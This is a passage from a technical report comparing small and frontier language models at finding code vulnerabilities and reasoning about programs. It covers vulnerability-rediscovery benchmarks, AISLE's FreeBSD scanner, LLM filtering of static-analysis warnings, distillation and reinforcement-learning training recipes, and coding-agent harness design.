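Semgrep concludes that finding a flaw is far harder than confirming one, and accuses AISLE of giving its models too precise a description. Fort had already conceded that the prompts contained hints and that the scores were an upper bound for an unaided scan. The two firms disagree less about the system than their posts suggest, because Semgrep also recommends that ordinary software choose the targets before a model looks at them. Semgrep's test does show that the frontier models of that spring also failed when given a file of well over a thousand lines instead of a single function. The test included no small models, so it cannot show whether they lose more when given the longer input.

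Newer models did somewhat better with whole files. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave models the right files for six flaws linked to Mythos. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, found the FreeBSD flaw in all three attempts and a flaw in the video library FFmpeg in two of three. Claude Opus 4.7 found only the FreeBSD flaw, and only once. No model found the other four.

AISLE has since built a larger test of this kind, *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), from 95 vulnerabilities that its own system had found in eight open-source projects. For each vulnerability, the model receives one to seven files, including the flawed one, and gets four attempts. A finding counts only if it matches the real flaw in location, cause and effect. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper-tier model, found 65 of the 95. Among the small models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B found 50 and gpt-oss-20b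 found 40.

These are good scores for models that run on a workstation, but no frontier model took part, so they don't measure the gap. An AI system had already found all the flaws in the test, which therefore left out harder ones that such systems miss. The median model found 81 per cent of the flaws in JavaScript but only 31 per cent of those in C, the language of both flaws in the April dispute. The models produced between 3.4 and 4.1 separate findings for each flaw they rediscovered. Every file in the test was chosen because of a known flaw, so a scan of the whole project would add false alarms from all the other files.

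### Scanning a whole kernel

Later in April, AISLE tested its second premise, that software can do the isolating. In *System Over Model*, Fort presented a deliberately simple scanner that reads every file in a project. For each file, a cheap model first writes a short security briefing. A second request is used to look for flaws, and each finding then goes through several rounds of review intended to reject it. The default model was GPT-5.4 nano, the cheapest in OpenAI's range at the time.

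On the whole FreeBSD file, which has 1,653 lines, gpt-oss-20b found the known flaw in two of three runs, Qwen3 32B in one, and gpt-oss-120b and the full GPT-5.4 in all three. These results are better than those Semgrep got from frontier models with a plain prompt, and they support the claim that the system matters. But the scanner's prompts concentrate on memory errors in C, the kind of flaw it had to find, and its developers already knew about this one. On the repaired file, almost no run reported the flaw, but Fort did not count reports of other flaws, so the runs may have contained other false alarms. The follow-up reports no detection of the OpenBSD flaw.

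Fort then ran the scanner on the entire FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, which has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. Fort sorted them by confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants. Several turned out to be real bugs. The maintainer of the affected code confirmed one, and FreeBSD's security team was investigating another, about 26 years old. All of this work cost less than $100 in model fees, a strong result for so small a model. But the final step of recognising the real bugs depended on Fort and on assistants whose models Fort does not name. Nobody knows how many real bugs were lower in the list.

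*System Over Model, Tested* describes an outside developer's run of AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two small models. The developer sells training courses in this kind of work. With Gemma 4 31B, 30 findings survived the review. The developer read all 30 against the source code and found one real defect, which was not the known flaw. With gpt-oss-20b, 21 findings survived, and the known flaw was again not among them.

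The two models missed the flaw for different reasons. Gemma described a safety check that the code doesn't contain. gpt-oss-20b found the flaw, but its three review rounds disagreed and the scanner dropped the finding. On repetition, Gemma found the flaw in all 17 further scans of that file, and gpt-oss-20b's finding survived 11 of 14 further reviews. Repetition did not remove the false alarms. An extra stage, in which the same model had to show that an attacker could reach the code, cut Gemma's 30 findings to 5. This stage also kept the known flaw in all five trials in which the developer supplied that finding. However, the developer describes the five remaining findings as harmless on inspection, which suggests that the stage also removed the one real defect.

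### Counting published vulnerabilities

AISLE's later replies rely instead on the public record of vulnerabilities that project maintainers have confirmed. In June, Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* compared the vulnerabilities credited to AISLE and Anthropic. Each had three in FreeBSD. In OpenSSL's April release, the maintainers credited AISLE with five and Anthropic with one, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer program curl, had already reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that Mythos had found one vulnerability there. In September, AISLE announced six more in curl, after systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had found none.

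Confirmed vulnerabilities are harder to dispute than scores on a company's own benchmark, and these counts are good evidence that AISLE's system finds real flaws in heavily checked software. But they are weak evidence about small models. AISLE says its commercial system uses a range of models, which has included Anthropic's, and it does not publish which model found which flaw. The counts also don't show how long each side searched, how much human effort went in or how many reports were wrong.

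Fort claims parity only in finding flaws, and accepts that Mythos is probably much more capable in general. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) cites independent evaluations in which Mythos was well ahead on security tasks of every other model available during the paper's study period.

*Code-Augur* (2026) provides the best outside support for AISLE's conclusion. It describes a harness that first infers what the code is supposed to guarantee and then looks for violations. With the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the harness found more bugs on average than Claude Code did with a Claude model, and the researchers confirmed every bug by reproducing it. However, they were testing a harness they had built themselves, and DeepSeek V4 Pro is not a small model.

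### Known flaws in complete projects

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven tools on complete projects, using 265 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java. The tools were four conventional static analysers, five research tools that use a language model, and two general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers work at universities and do not sell a scanner.

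The general agents found the most flaws. Codex found 66 of the 110 in C and C++ and 99 of the 155 in Java, while Claude Code found 65 and 127 respectively. The conventional analysers found no more than about 15 per cent of the Java flaws.

The comparison is the strongest support for AISLE's third step, though it does not favour specialised tools. RepoAudit, one of the research tools, found 2 of the 110 C and C++ flaws when it ran on GPT-5.4, while Codex found 66 on the same model. Moving the research tools from their original models to GPT-5.4 generally made little difference to how many flaws they found, though it reduced false alarms in some cases. A rigid system can therefore keep a strong model from finding flaws. Li and colleagues tested no small models in Codex or Claude Code, so the comparison does not show whether a good system can make up for a weak model. On ICALL-BENCH, cheaper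 models with full agent tools still fell far behind.

The agents missed many flaws because their searches failed to find the relevant code. In one case, a program reserved memory with its own function, `nlmsg_new`, and then returned early without releasing it. Both agents searched the file of more than 17,000 lines for functions that reserve memory, but neither noticed this one. Li and colleagues then gave the tools a complete list of each project's functions for reserving and releasing memory. Of 50 flaws of this type, Codex found 45 with the list, up from 34, Claude Code found 48, up from 40, and the conventional analyser CodeQL found 28, up from 3. The agents could recognise most of the flaws they had missed once they knew which functions to look for.

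Li and colleagues also ran the tools on current versions of 24 projects and modules, where nobody knew in advance what was wrong. Codex reported 44 problems, 9 of them false. Claude Code reported 131, and 103 were false. CodeQL reported 6,345 possible problems of a single type in one project, and about three quarters of the 300 that Li and colleagues sampled were false. The false count for Codex may be too low, because the researchers used Codex to judge which warnings were real. They checked 621 of its judgements by hand and agreed with 94 per cent, but that check covered the warnings of all the tools together, so it might not reveal whether Codex was more lenient towards its own warnings.

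Both agents reported only a few problems per project, in code that often ran to hundreds of thousands of lines. Their specificity per function must therefore have been far above 90 per cent, yet most of Claude Code's warnings were wrong.

### Sorting another tool's warnings

A model that sorts the warnings of a conventional analyser has easier arithmetic, because the analyser has already done the search. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, studied 433 warnings from an analyser that the technology company Tencent runs on its advertising software. Developers had established that 105 were real bugs and 328 were false alarms. About one warning in four was therefore real, instead of one function in 1,000. At a specificity of 90 per cent, a model would leave about 33 false alarms among the 105 real bugs. (Tencent's true share of false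 alarms is higher, above 90 per cent, because the researchers had to discard many warnings with incomplete records.)

With a plain prompt, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Coder removed 26 to 52 per cent of the false alarms and wrongly dismissed 16 to 38 per cent of the real bugs. In a hybrid method, static analysis extracts the conditions that a run must meet to reach the bug, and the model judges whether any run could meet them. With this method, the four models removed 94 to 98 per cent of the false alarms and wrongly dismissed 12 to 25 per cent of the real bugs.

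The method also shrank the differences between models. Their overall accuracy ranged from 40 to 55 per cent with the plain prompt and from 93 to 94 per cent with the hybrid. It's unclear whether any of the four was small. Du and colleagues do not give the size of the Qwen model, and the source they cite for it describes an older one with 32 billion parameters.

A Tencent developer takes 10 to 20 minutes to check a warning by hand, so the 100 false alarms per flaw in the earlier calculation would take 17 to 33 hours. A model checks a warning in about two minutes for at most 12 cents. The hybrid's remaining errors were mostly on long chains. The warnings that no method judged correctly came from functions that were on average about 96 lines longer than usual, with 21 more conditions. Du and colleagues say that most warnings in their data involve only short pieces of code, and that results get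 worse when the reasoning spans several functions.

Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2025) tested ten models in *ZeroFalse*, including gpt-oss-20b, which is certainly small. They gave the models warnings raised by CodeQL, along with the path that the data takes through the program and a checklist for that type of flaw. On the OWASP benchmark, the source of the Java program in Fort's test, gpt-oss-20b beat GPT-5, scoring 0.884 against 0.811 on F1, which combines precision and recall. This agrees with Fort's result and is based on 1,974 warnings, whereas Fort used one program. But the benchmark is public and artificial, and the order reversed on 58 warnings from seven real Java projects, where GPT-5 scored 0.955 and gpt-oss-20b 0.904.

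This modest gap understates the difference for a security tool. Iranmanesh and colleagues count a correctly dismissed false alarm as a success, so their F1 doesn't directly measure how many real vulnerabilities a model keeps. Their other figures imply that, of the 35 false alarms from the real projects, gpt-oss-20b removed 33 and GPT-5 removed 32. But gpt-oss-20b also dismissed 5 of the 23 real vulnerabilities, while GPT-5 dismissed none. The sample is small and includes several warnings from each project, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

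The richer prompt mattered more than the choice between these two models. With only the warning and a few lines of code, gpt-oss-20b scored 0.523 and GPT-5 scored 0.621. A builder who gives a small model the full path of the data can expect it to filter out about as many false alarms as a frontier model would. The builder should have someone check a sample of the warnings the model dismisses, because a real flaw dismissed by mistake stays in the program, whereas a false alarm that gets through takes a developer a few minutes to deal with.

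## Training small models to reason about code

Developers can train a small model further if it is too weak for a job, and several results suggest that training matters more than size. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* tested fourteen models on judging whether C programs broke a given rule, such as never overflowing an integer. Mistral's models, from 8 billion to 675 billion parameters, all caught between 41 and 51 per cent of the violations, while the small model gpt-oss-20b caught 84 per cent. In *SWE-TRACE*, Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) conclude from their work on repair agents that how a model learns matters at least as much as its parameter count.

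If training explained the whole gap, models of different sizes would score about the same after the same training. A well-trained small model would also score about as well as frontier models released around the same time. Researchers can test both predictions using published training recipes.

### Three training methods

In distillation, a larger model, the teacher, writes solutions to many problems, including its reasoning. A program discards the solutions that fail some check. The small model, the student, then trains to predict each token of the remaining solutions from the text before it. The student learns to imitate good solutions but gets no feedback on its own attempts.

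Reinforcement learning supplies that feedback. The student attempts the problems itself, and a checker, such as a test suite, decides the reward. In one widely used version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the student attempts each problem several times, and each attempt gets the score

(its reward − the group's average reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training then makes the tokens in attempts with positive scores more probable and those in attempts with negative scores less probable. Suppose two of five attempts pass, and a pass earns a reward of 2. The average is 0.8 and the standard deviation about 0.98, so each pass scores about 1.22 and each failure about −0.82. If all five fail, no attempt is better than the others and the student learns nothing from the problem. The student therefore needs some skill before this training starts, which is one reason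 most recipes begin with distillation.

When the reward depends only on the final answer, a lucky guess gets the same reward as sound reasoning. Supervision on execution traces is meant to fix this. A tool runs the program and records the values of its variables at chosen points, and the student trains on those values as well as on the final answer. Because the values come from a real run, nobody has to label them by hand.

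### Predicting what code does

Tang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *CODEREASONER*, first examined why a small model fails by reading 50 of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers on CRUXEval. In 47 of them, the model had understood the code but made a mistake in carrying it out. For example, one function runs a loop only while a string contains the letter `a`. The model explained this correctly, then entered the loop for the string `biec`.

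The training data consists of short programs that combine methods of Python's built-in types with nested calls, loops and conditions. The teacher was QwQ-32B, itself a small model. The student first trained to predict outputs from inputs, and inputs from outputs, on about 17,000 cases that the teacher had worked through. It then trained with GRPO on almost 19,000 more, with no reward for answers that were wrong or longer than 4,096 tokens.

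Tang and colleagues tested three student models on eight tasks. Some came from CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems. The others came from REval, where a model must predict whether a line will run, what value a variable holds, which line runs next and what the program outputs.

| Student | Average before | Average after | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
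| Llama 3 8B | 39.4% | 51.6% | 12.2 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 59.0% | 77.1% | 18.1 | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 71.3% | 84.0% | 12.7 | 44% |

Training removed the same share of errors from both Qwen models, and the gap between them shrank from 12 points to 7. The paper expresses each gain as a percentage of the starting score, which gives 31 per cent for the two smaller models and 17.8 per cent for the largest. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, appears to have benefited least by this measure because it had fewer errors to remove.

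Neither stage of training achieved much alone. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 61.0 per cent with distillation only and 60.0 per cent with reinforcement learning only. After distillation, the model tended to give rambling answers. The share of its attempts that hit the length limit fell from about 35 per cent at the start of reinforcement learning to 5 per cent by the end.

The training hardly helped the models predict which line would run next, one of the tasks in REval. The 7-billion-parameter model's score went from 49.7 to 51.4 per cent, and the 14-billion-parameter model's went from 61.0 to 60.6. This is worrying for bug-finding tools, which have to follow a program through its branches.

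*StepCodeReasoner* trains a small model directly on the intermediate steps. A larger model adds print statements to each program, after important assignments and just before a function returns. The smaller model has to predict each printed value in turn, and each correct prediction earns part of the reward. In one of the paper's examples, an attempt gets three of six printed values wrong but gives the right final answer, and earns 1.48 out of 2. A reward based on the answer alone would have given it the full 2.

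The resulting 7-billion-parameter model averaged 82.9 per cent on REval, against 72.3 for Tang and colleagues' model of the same size, 75.5 for a 72-billion Qwen model and 77.3 for GPT-4o. On CRUXEval it averaged 91.1 per cent, against 82.0 for Qwen3-Coder 30B and 85.6 for GPT-4o. It also did better at predicting the next line to run, at 63.1 per cent, though GPT-4o and a 32-billion Qwen model remained ahead. Its intermediate values were right 81 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for Tang and colleagues' model, so the extra reward made the reasoning more accurate.

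The comparison with larger models is much less impressive than it looks. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and has no reasoning training. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already almost perfect on CRUXEval in Yan and colleagues' tests of August 2025, so the small model made several times as many mistakes as a frontier model from the year before. The small model was also tested with the added print statements, which the other models did not get. Without them, it scored 84.8 per cent on CRUXEval and 77.0 on LiveCodeBench, slightly below Tang and colleagues' 86.0 and 77.7. A tool would have to add such statements to every program it analyses, and if it can do that, it can often run the program instead.

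The method is also of little help with long chains of reasoning, because the print statements never go inside loops and the training set excludes any program that prints more than ten lines.

### Learning from traces of bugs

An ordinary trace covers one input. Symbolic execution treats the inputs as unknowns and works out the conditions under which a program takes each path, so one trace can cover many inputs. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* applied a symbolic execution tool called Soteria to about a million C files and obtained about 34,000 usable traces. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 3,208 of these, in which Soteria had proved that a bug occurs on every feasible input. The training took about ten minutes on eight accelerators.

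| Qwen3-8B | Violations caught, no reasoning | Violations caught, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 49.4% | 48.0% |
| Trained on 3,208 bug traces | 56.7% | 67.3% |

Reasoning didn't help this model until it was trained on the traces. Training on all 34,495 traces made it worse, and it then caught 39.9 per cent without reasoning. Training on only the source files of the 3,208 programs gave 40.2 per cent, so the benefit came from the traces, not from more C code. The model also improved on data races, in which two threads use the same memory at once without coordination. Soteria doesn't check for these, so the model seems to have learned something fairly general.

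The trained model still did much worse on longer programs, as the earlier figures showed. It also gave no usable verdict on 13.4 per cent of the tasks, usually because it ran out of tokens while reasoning. These count as errors, so the share of sound programs it passed fell from 90.7 to 78.0 per cent. Among tasks where it reached a verdict, that share was unchanged at about 91 per cent. Tripling the token limit raised the overall score by only 1.8 points.

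Qwen3-32B, with reasoning but without the special training, averaged 86.5 per cent over violations and sound programs, while the trained 8-billion-parameter model averaged 72.7. In this comparison, having four times the parameters helped more than the special training. Nobody has yet reported how training on the same traces affects the larger model.

### Writing and repairing code

Two studies applied one recipe to three sizes of student. Ahmad, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *OPENCODEREASONING-II*, had DeepSeek-R1 solve about 34,000 contest problems many times over in Python and C++, which gave 2.5 million solutions with reasoning. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, trained repair agents on the work of Qwen3-Coder, which has 480 billion parameters. Their results, with the contest problems in Python, were:

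| Test | 7B student | 14B student | 32B student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest problems, easy | 97.0% | 97.9% | 97.9% | 98.5% |
| Contest problems, medium | 71.1% | 75.4% | 77.1% | 79.8% |
| Contest problems, hard | 20.9% | 26.8% | 31.8% | 37.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.7% | 60.8% | 62.2% | 69.6% |

On easy contest problems, even the 7-billion-parameter student is within two points of its teacher, but on hard ones it solves little more than half as many as the teacher does. Larger students score at least as high in every row, so the same training does not make models of different sizes perform equally. Still, the extra parameters sometimes help very little. On repairs, the 14-billion-parameter student comes within 1.4 points of one more than twice its size, which matters to tool builders who are short of memory.

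More data helped the smallest student most. Ahmad and colleagues compared their models with earlier ones trained on only 737,000 solutions. On Python problems of all difficulties, the 7-billion-parameter student rose from 51.3 to 55.2 per cent, the 14-billion student stayed at 59.4, and the 32-billion student rose from 61.7 to 62.1. They suspect that the largest student has little left to learn from more solutions to the same kinds of problem.

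Data for repair agents is harder to get, because running a project's tests requires a working installation of that project. Ludwig and colleagues avoided most of this work by distilling in two stages. In the first, the teacher worked on about 150,000 real code changes by reading and editing files, without being able to run the project. The researchers discarded the 35 per cent of attempts in which the teacher tried to run code, and kept 300,000 attempts after further filtering. The second stage used about 13,000 attempts in which the teacher could run everything. Without the first stage, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 55.7 per cent instead of 62.2. The first stage also helped on a version of the benchmark covering other programming languages, where the student scored 44.1 per cent with it and 30.8 without it, although all the training was in Python.

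The study also tested models that could not run code, and this shows what the student failed to learn:

| Model | Cannot run code | Can run code |
|---|---|---|
| 32B student | 57.7% | 62.2% |
| Teacher, Qwen3-Coder 480B | 59.4% | 69.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 69.5% | 80.2% |

When it can only read the code, the student repairs it almost as well as its teacher. Running the code raises the scores of the two other models by about 10 points, but the student's by less than half that. On the version with other languages, it raises the teacher's score by 10 points and the student's by 2. The student therefore learned to write plausible fixes much better than it learned to use test results. One likely reason is that only about 4 per cent of its training attempts involved running the code, and the researchers kept some attempts that had failed. This is a serious weakness on long tasks, where success depends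 heavily on how often an agent repairs its own errors.

### Rewards for the way an agent works

Han and colleagues tried to train agents to waste fewer steps. They used language models to plant bugs in functions covered by the tests of 77 projects, and kept about 60,000 bugs. Claude and MiniMax models acted as teachers and repaired them. At each step the teacher proposed several actions, and a checker with access to the bug's location and the intended fix picked the best one. Student models trained on these shorter repairs did better than those trained on ordinary successful ones. Qwen3-4B rose from 33.6 to 37.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, and Qwen3-30B-A3B from 56.4 to 59.2, while using 20 to 30 per cent fewer tokens.

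The next stage was reinforcement learning. With passing the tests as the only reward, the 30-billion model improved to 61.1 per cent, but the 4-billion model fell to 36.2. Han and colleagues attribute the weakness of this reward to how little it reveals: it comes only at the end of a long attempt, and treats a near miss like a hopeless failure. They added a score s, between 0 and 1, from a second model that judges the attempt against a list of criteria for that particular bug, such as editing the right function and not repeating useless test runs. The reward is

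- γ + (1 − γ)s if the tests pass,
- (1 − γ)s if they fail,

where γ is a constant between ½ and 1. If γ is 0.75, a passing attempt earns at least 0.75 and a failing one at most 0.25, so good manners can never outweigh a wrong fix. With this reward the two models reached 38.9 and 63.5 per cent.

The second model can also help during use by scoring several actions that the agent proposes at each step, so that the agent carries out only the best. This search raised the 30-billion-parameter model's score to 71.2 per cent but increased the average time per issue from 22 to 37 minutes. The 4-billion-parameter model gained less than two points, so the gap between the two models widened from 25 points to 30.

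That 25-point gap is strong evidence that training alone doesn't determine performance, since both models come from the Qwen3 family and were trained with the same recipe. Active parameters don't explain the gap either, because the 30-billion model uses only 3.3 billion parameters per token, fewer than the 4-billion model. Active parameters seemed to predict the scores of Qwen3 models on SX-Bench, but the total number of parameters evidently matters a lot for repairs, perhaps because a larger model can store more knowledge of libraries and common bugs.

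### Skill that depends on the set-up

An agent trained on hundreds of thousands of attempts in one harness learns that harness's commands and conventions along with the general skill. The main scores for Ludwig and colleagues' agents all come from OpenHands, an open-source harness in which they gave the agent four tools. The main scores for Han and colleagues' agents all come from mini-SWE-agent. These scores don't show how the agents would do in a builder's own harness, with different tools and instructions.

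Some other results are concerning. *StepCodeReasoner* lost its lead when the test programs had no print statements. Tang and colleagues' training raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy at predicting outputs on CRUXEval from 39.3 to 71.0 per cent, but lowered its accuracy at predicting the value of a variable at a given line from 38.8 to 12.9 per cent. SemCoder, an earlier model trained on worked examples of code execution, gave no meaningful answers to two of REval's four kinds of question.

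A model can avoid this kind of loss. In Liu and Han's study, Qwen3.8-27B scored about the same in two quite different harnesses, probably because its maker had trained it for general use. Builders who download a specialised agent should still test it in their own harness before trusting a published score.

### Reasoning that never reaches an answer

A small model trained to reason at length can fail in a new way, by running out of tokens before it starts its answer. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) tested seven open-weight reasoning models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, allowing up to 32,000 tokens for each coding task. On several combinations of model and benchmark, more than half of the attempts failed this way. In 94 per cent of all such failures, the model was repeating the same text.

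Larger models have this problem less often. Qwen3-8B ran out of tokens on 21 per cent of tasks on average, while Qwen3-32B almost never did except on contest problems. CodeReason-7B, from NVIDIA's OpenCodeReasoning series, was trained specifically for code reasoning but still ran out on more than 45 per cent of tasks with the most helpful prompt tested. The rates might be lower in ordinary use, because the models in these tests always chose the most probable next token, and some randomness can break a loop.

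Switching reasoning off is a poor general remedy, since reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's scores by 25 and 30 points on the two sets of contest problems. Two prompts asking for brevity also lowered the same model's scores by 17 to 19 points. The more reliable method was to limit the length of the reasoning, insert the marker that ends it when the model reached the limit, and make the model answer from the reasoning so far. With a suitable limit, CodeReason-7B gained almost 20 points. But the best limit varied between models, and OpenReason-7B did best with no reasoning. Builders can only use this method if they control how the model generates text, which is an advantage of running the model themselves.

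Very small models without reasoning training may do worse when a prompt asks them to reason. Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026), in *Think Less, Code Better*, added an instruction to think step by step to a standard set of short Python problems. The accuracy of the instruction-trained Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 64.6 to 49.4 per cent. The 7- and 14-billion versions changed by −0.6 and +2.4 points, which could be chance. Some of the smallest model's extra failures came from a 512-token limit, which cut off 9 per cent of its answers, up from 1 per cent without the instruction. But accuracy also fell by 14 points among the answers that fit, so a longer limit would not have restored its score.

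### How much of the gap training closes

Training lets small models outperform large models that are a year or two older or that were not trained to reason. It closes perhaps half to three quarters of the gap between small and large models released at the same time.

Before further training, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B solves 9 per cent of the repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, according to Han and colleagues. Ludwig and colleagues' training raises this to 62.2 per cent. MiniMax-M2.5, an open-weight model released about two months before their paper, scores 80.2 per cent in the same harness as the trained model. Training therefore closed about three quarters of the 71-point gap, although the 9 per cent figure comes from a different harness. Some of the remaining 18 points may reflect larger models' better memory of published fixes.

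Han and colleagues compare their 30-billion-parameter agent with Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 74.2 per cent. The small model is 3 points behind when it uses guided search, which Gemini did not have, and 11 points behind without it. Google was already offering the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro when the paper appeared in April 2026.

The best comparison for analysing C code uses the longer programs, of 101 to 200 lines. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 77.7 per cent of the violations in these programs, 47 points more than Qwen3-8B did before it was trained on bug traces. The training narrowed that gap by 27 points. The comparison favours Qwen3-8B because it reasoned before answering and Opus did not.

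The makers of small models use these methods on a far larger scale than any academic group. Qwen3.8-27B was trained this way and still fell well behind GPT-5.6 Sol on the long program runs in the October 2026 test. Larger models also benefit from reinforcement learning and better data, so the gap to the frontier reopens with each generation. A builder whose tool needs only short chains of reasoning can expect a well-trained model of 7 to 14 billion parameters to do most of what a large one does. Further training is also worthwhile for long chains, but a large gap will probably remain.

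## Tools, checks and help from a larger model

A builder can also change the system around a small model without training the model further. Ordinary software can take over some of the steps, and the harness can control what the model reads and which actions it can take. A checker can pick a good answer out of several attempts, or a larger model can plan and review. Some of these measures help large models as much as small ones, so they don't narrow the gap.

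### Letting ordinary software do part of the reasoning

Program analysis software follows fixed rules and tracks each step reliably, so it can cut down the code that a model has to read. *Large Language Model Powered Symbolic Execution* (Li, Meng and Duck, 2025) presents a tool called AutoExe that does this. AutoExe groups a program's possible runs by the path they take. For each group, it writes a slice, a shortened program that keeps only the statements on that path relevant to the question. The slice states the conditions for taking the path as assumptions, and the model judges each slice separately.

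One example is a Python function that rounds a number to the nearest integer, and rounds numbers ending in .5 away from zero. The result can be further from zero than the input, since 1.5 becomes 2, but GPT-4o mini, given the whole function, answered that this never happens. AutoExe produced a slice containing only the path for positive numbers ending in .5, which cut the code from 430 tokens to 69. Given the slice, the same model answered correctly.

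Li, Meng and Duck tested seven open-weight models on 116 questions of this kind about short Python and C programs. With slices, Llama 3.1 8B went from 78 to 93 per cent correct and Gemma 3 4B from 69 to 80. The researchers conclude that small models benefit most, but the gains did not shrink steadily with model size. Llama 3.3 70B gained 6 points, Phi-4 with 14 billion parameters gained 2, and Gemma 3 27B lost 6.

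They also tried five real crashes in programs for X11, a window system for Unix computers. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B each recognised none of the crashes from whole source files, one from the relevant functions and three from slices, which averaged about 0.5% of the length of the files. However, the models were given the slice that contained the bug and the condition that the crash violates, so the test measured whether they could recognise a bug, not whether they could find one. It included no sound programs, so it could not measure how often the models would flag a sound program as buggy.

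Slicing removes distracting code but leaves the chain of dependent steps intact. In the `search` example, all three functions would stay in the slice. Software can shorten the chain if it also handles what happens after the model answers.

*Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) tested how much of the work to leave to the model when answering questions about two Java projects with Joern, a tool that turns a program into a searchable graph of its structure and data flows. Joern has its own query language, of which models have seen few examples. In the first arrangement, the model wrote the query. In the second, it filled in a form (a JSON object with fixed fields, such as where the data starts and ends), and ordinary software turned the form into a query. In the third, the model was an agent that could call five search tools freely. The table gives the share of attempts with the right result, for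 20 questions asked three times each.

| Model | Writes the query | Fills in the form | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 43% | 58% | 25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30% | 55% | not counted |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32% | 35% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 35% | 15% |

(Technical failures at the hosting service spoiled most of the Llama 3.3 agent runs.)

The form widened the gap, helping the large models by 15 and 25 points and the small ones by only 3 and 5. But the small models' trouble was mostly with the format. Qwen2.5 7B failed to produce a usable form in 35 per cent of attempts and Llama 3.1 8B in 47 per cent, while the large models never failed. About 54 per cent of Qwen's usable forms and 66 per cent of Llama's gave the right result, roughly the same as for the large models. The small models may have managed the form mainly on easier questions, but judging by these figures, a builder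 could close much of the gap by forcing the output into the right format. A builder who runs the model can do this by blocking any token that would break the format. Narasimhan proposes this but did not test it.

The agents did worst although they used the most tokens. With Qwen2.5 72B, the agent used about eight times as many as the form. As an agent, Qwen2.5 7B answered none of the data-flow questions. All four models date from 2024, and current ones are much better at using tools. Narasimhan wrote the software behind the form to cover all 20 questions, an advantage that a real tool would lack. A question that the form can't express would get no answer.

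### Managing what the model reads and does

Agents on long tasks need more freedom than a form allows, and the design of their harness matters. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness with parts that they could switch on and off. They tested NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 at 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters, and Mistral Medium 3.5 at 128 billion. Each model ran SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1 in 22 versions of the harness, for a total of 176 settings.

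The planning part makes the model write a plan at the start and shows it the current version before every action. The tools part offers ready-made commands for reading, searching and editing files. Without it, the model has to do everything by typing commands into a shell. The results on SWE-bench Verified, with the average cost per task, were:

| Harness | Nemotron-3 30B | Nemotron-3 120B | Nemotron-3 550B |
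|---|---|---|---|
| Plan and ready-made tools | 25.2% ($0.09) | 44.0% ($0.34) | 65.8% ($2.33) |
| No plan | 13.6% ($0.02) | 46.6% ($0.25) | 67.8% ($3.31) |
| Shell only | 10.2% ($0.03) | 42.4% ($0.35) | 69.4% ($1.11) |

Planning nearly doubled the smallest model's score. Without a plan, 69 per cent of its runs ended before it had edited any file, and half lasted no more than five turns. With a plan, only 28 per cent ended without an edit. The largest model edited files with or without a plan, and planning mainly reduced its repeated checking after the fix. This lowered the cost by about 30 per cent and the score by 2 points, which was not statistically significant.

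The ready-made tools helped the smallest model because, with only the shell, it kept calling tools from its training that this harness didn't have. On Terminal-Bench, 66 per cent of its shell-only runs ended this way. The largest model wrote long shell commands that did several things at once, so it finished more tasks for less than half the money. Size doesn't fully explain the results, since Mistral Medium lost 23 points on SWE-bench Verified when it had only the shell but gained 7 on Terminal-Bench.

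With both parts on, the 30-billion-parameter model trails the 550-billion-parameter one by 41 points, down from 59 when both have only the shell. If each model gets the harness that suits it best, the gap is 44 points. A good harness therefore prevents small-model failures that have little to do with reasoning, but most of the gap remains.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a cleaned-up version of the repair benchmark, gives further evidence that weaker models depend more on the harness. Across three harnesses, the scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each varied by no more than 2 points, while those of a weaker model, Inkling, ranged from 84.1 to 91.6 per cent. The two stronger models were close to the maximum score, which hides some of their variation. On the 51 hardest tasks, Kimi K3 solved between 41 and 45 depending on the harness, and Inkling between 21 and 32.

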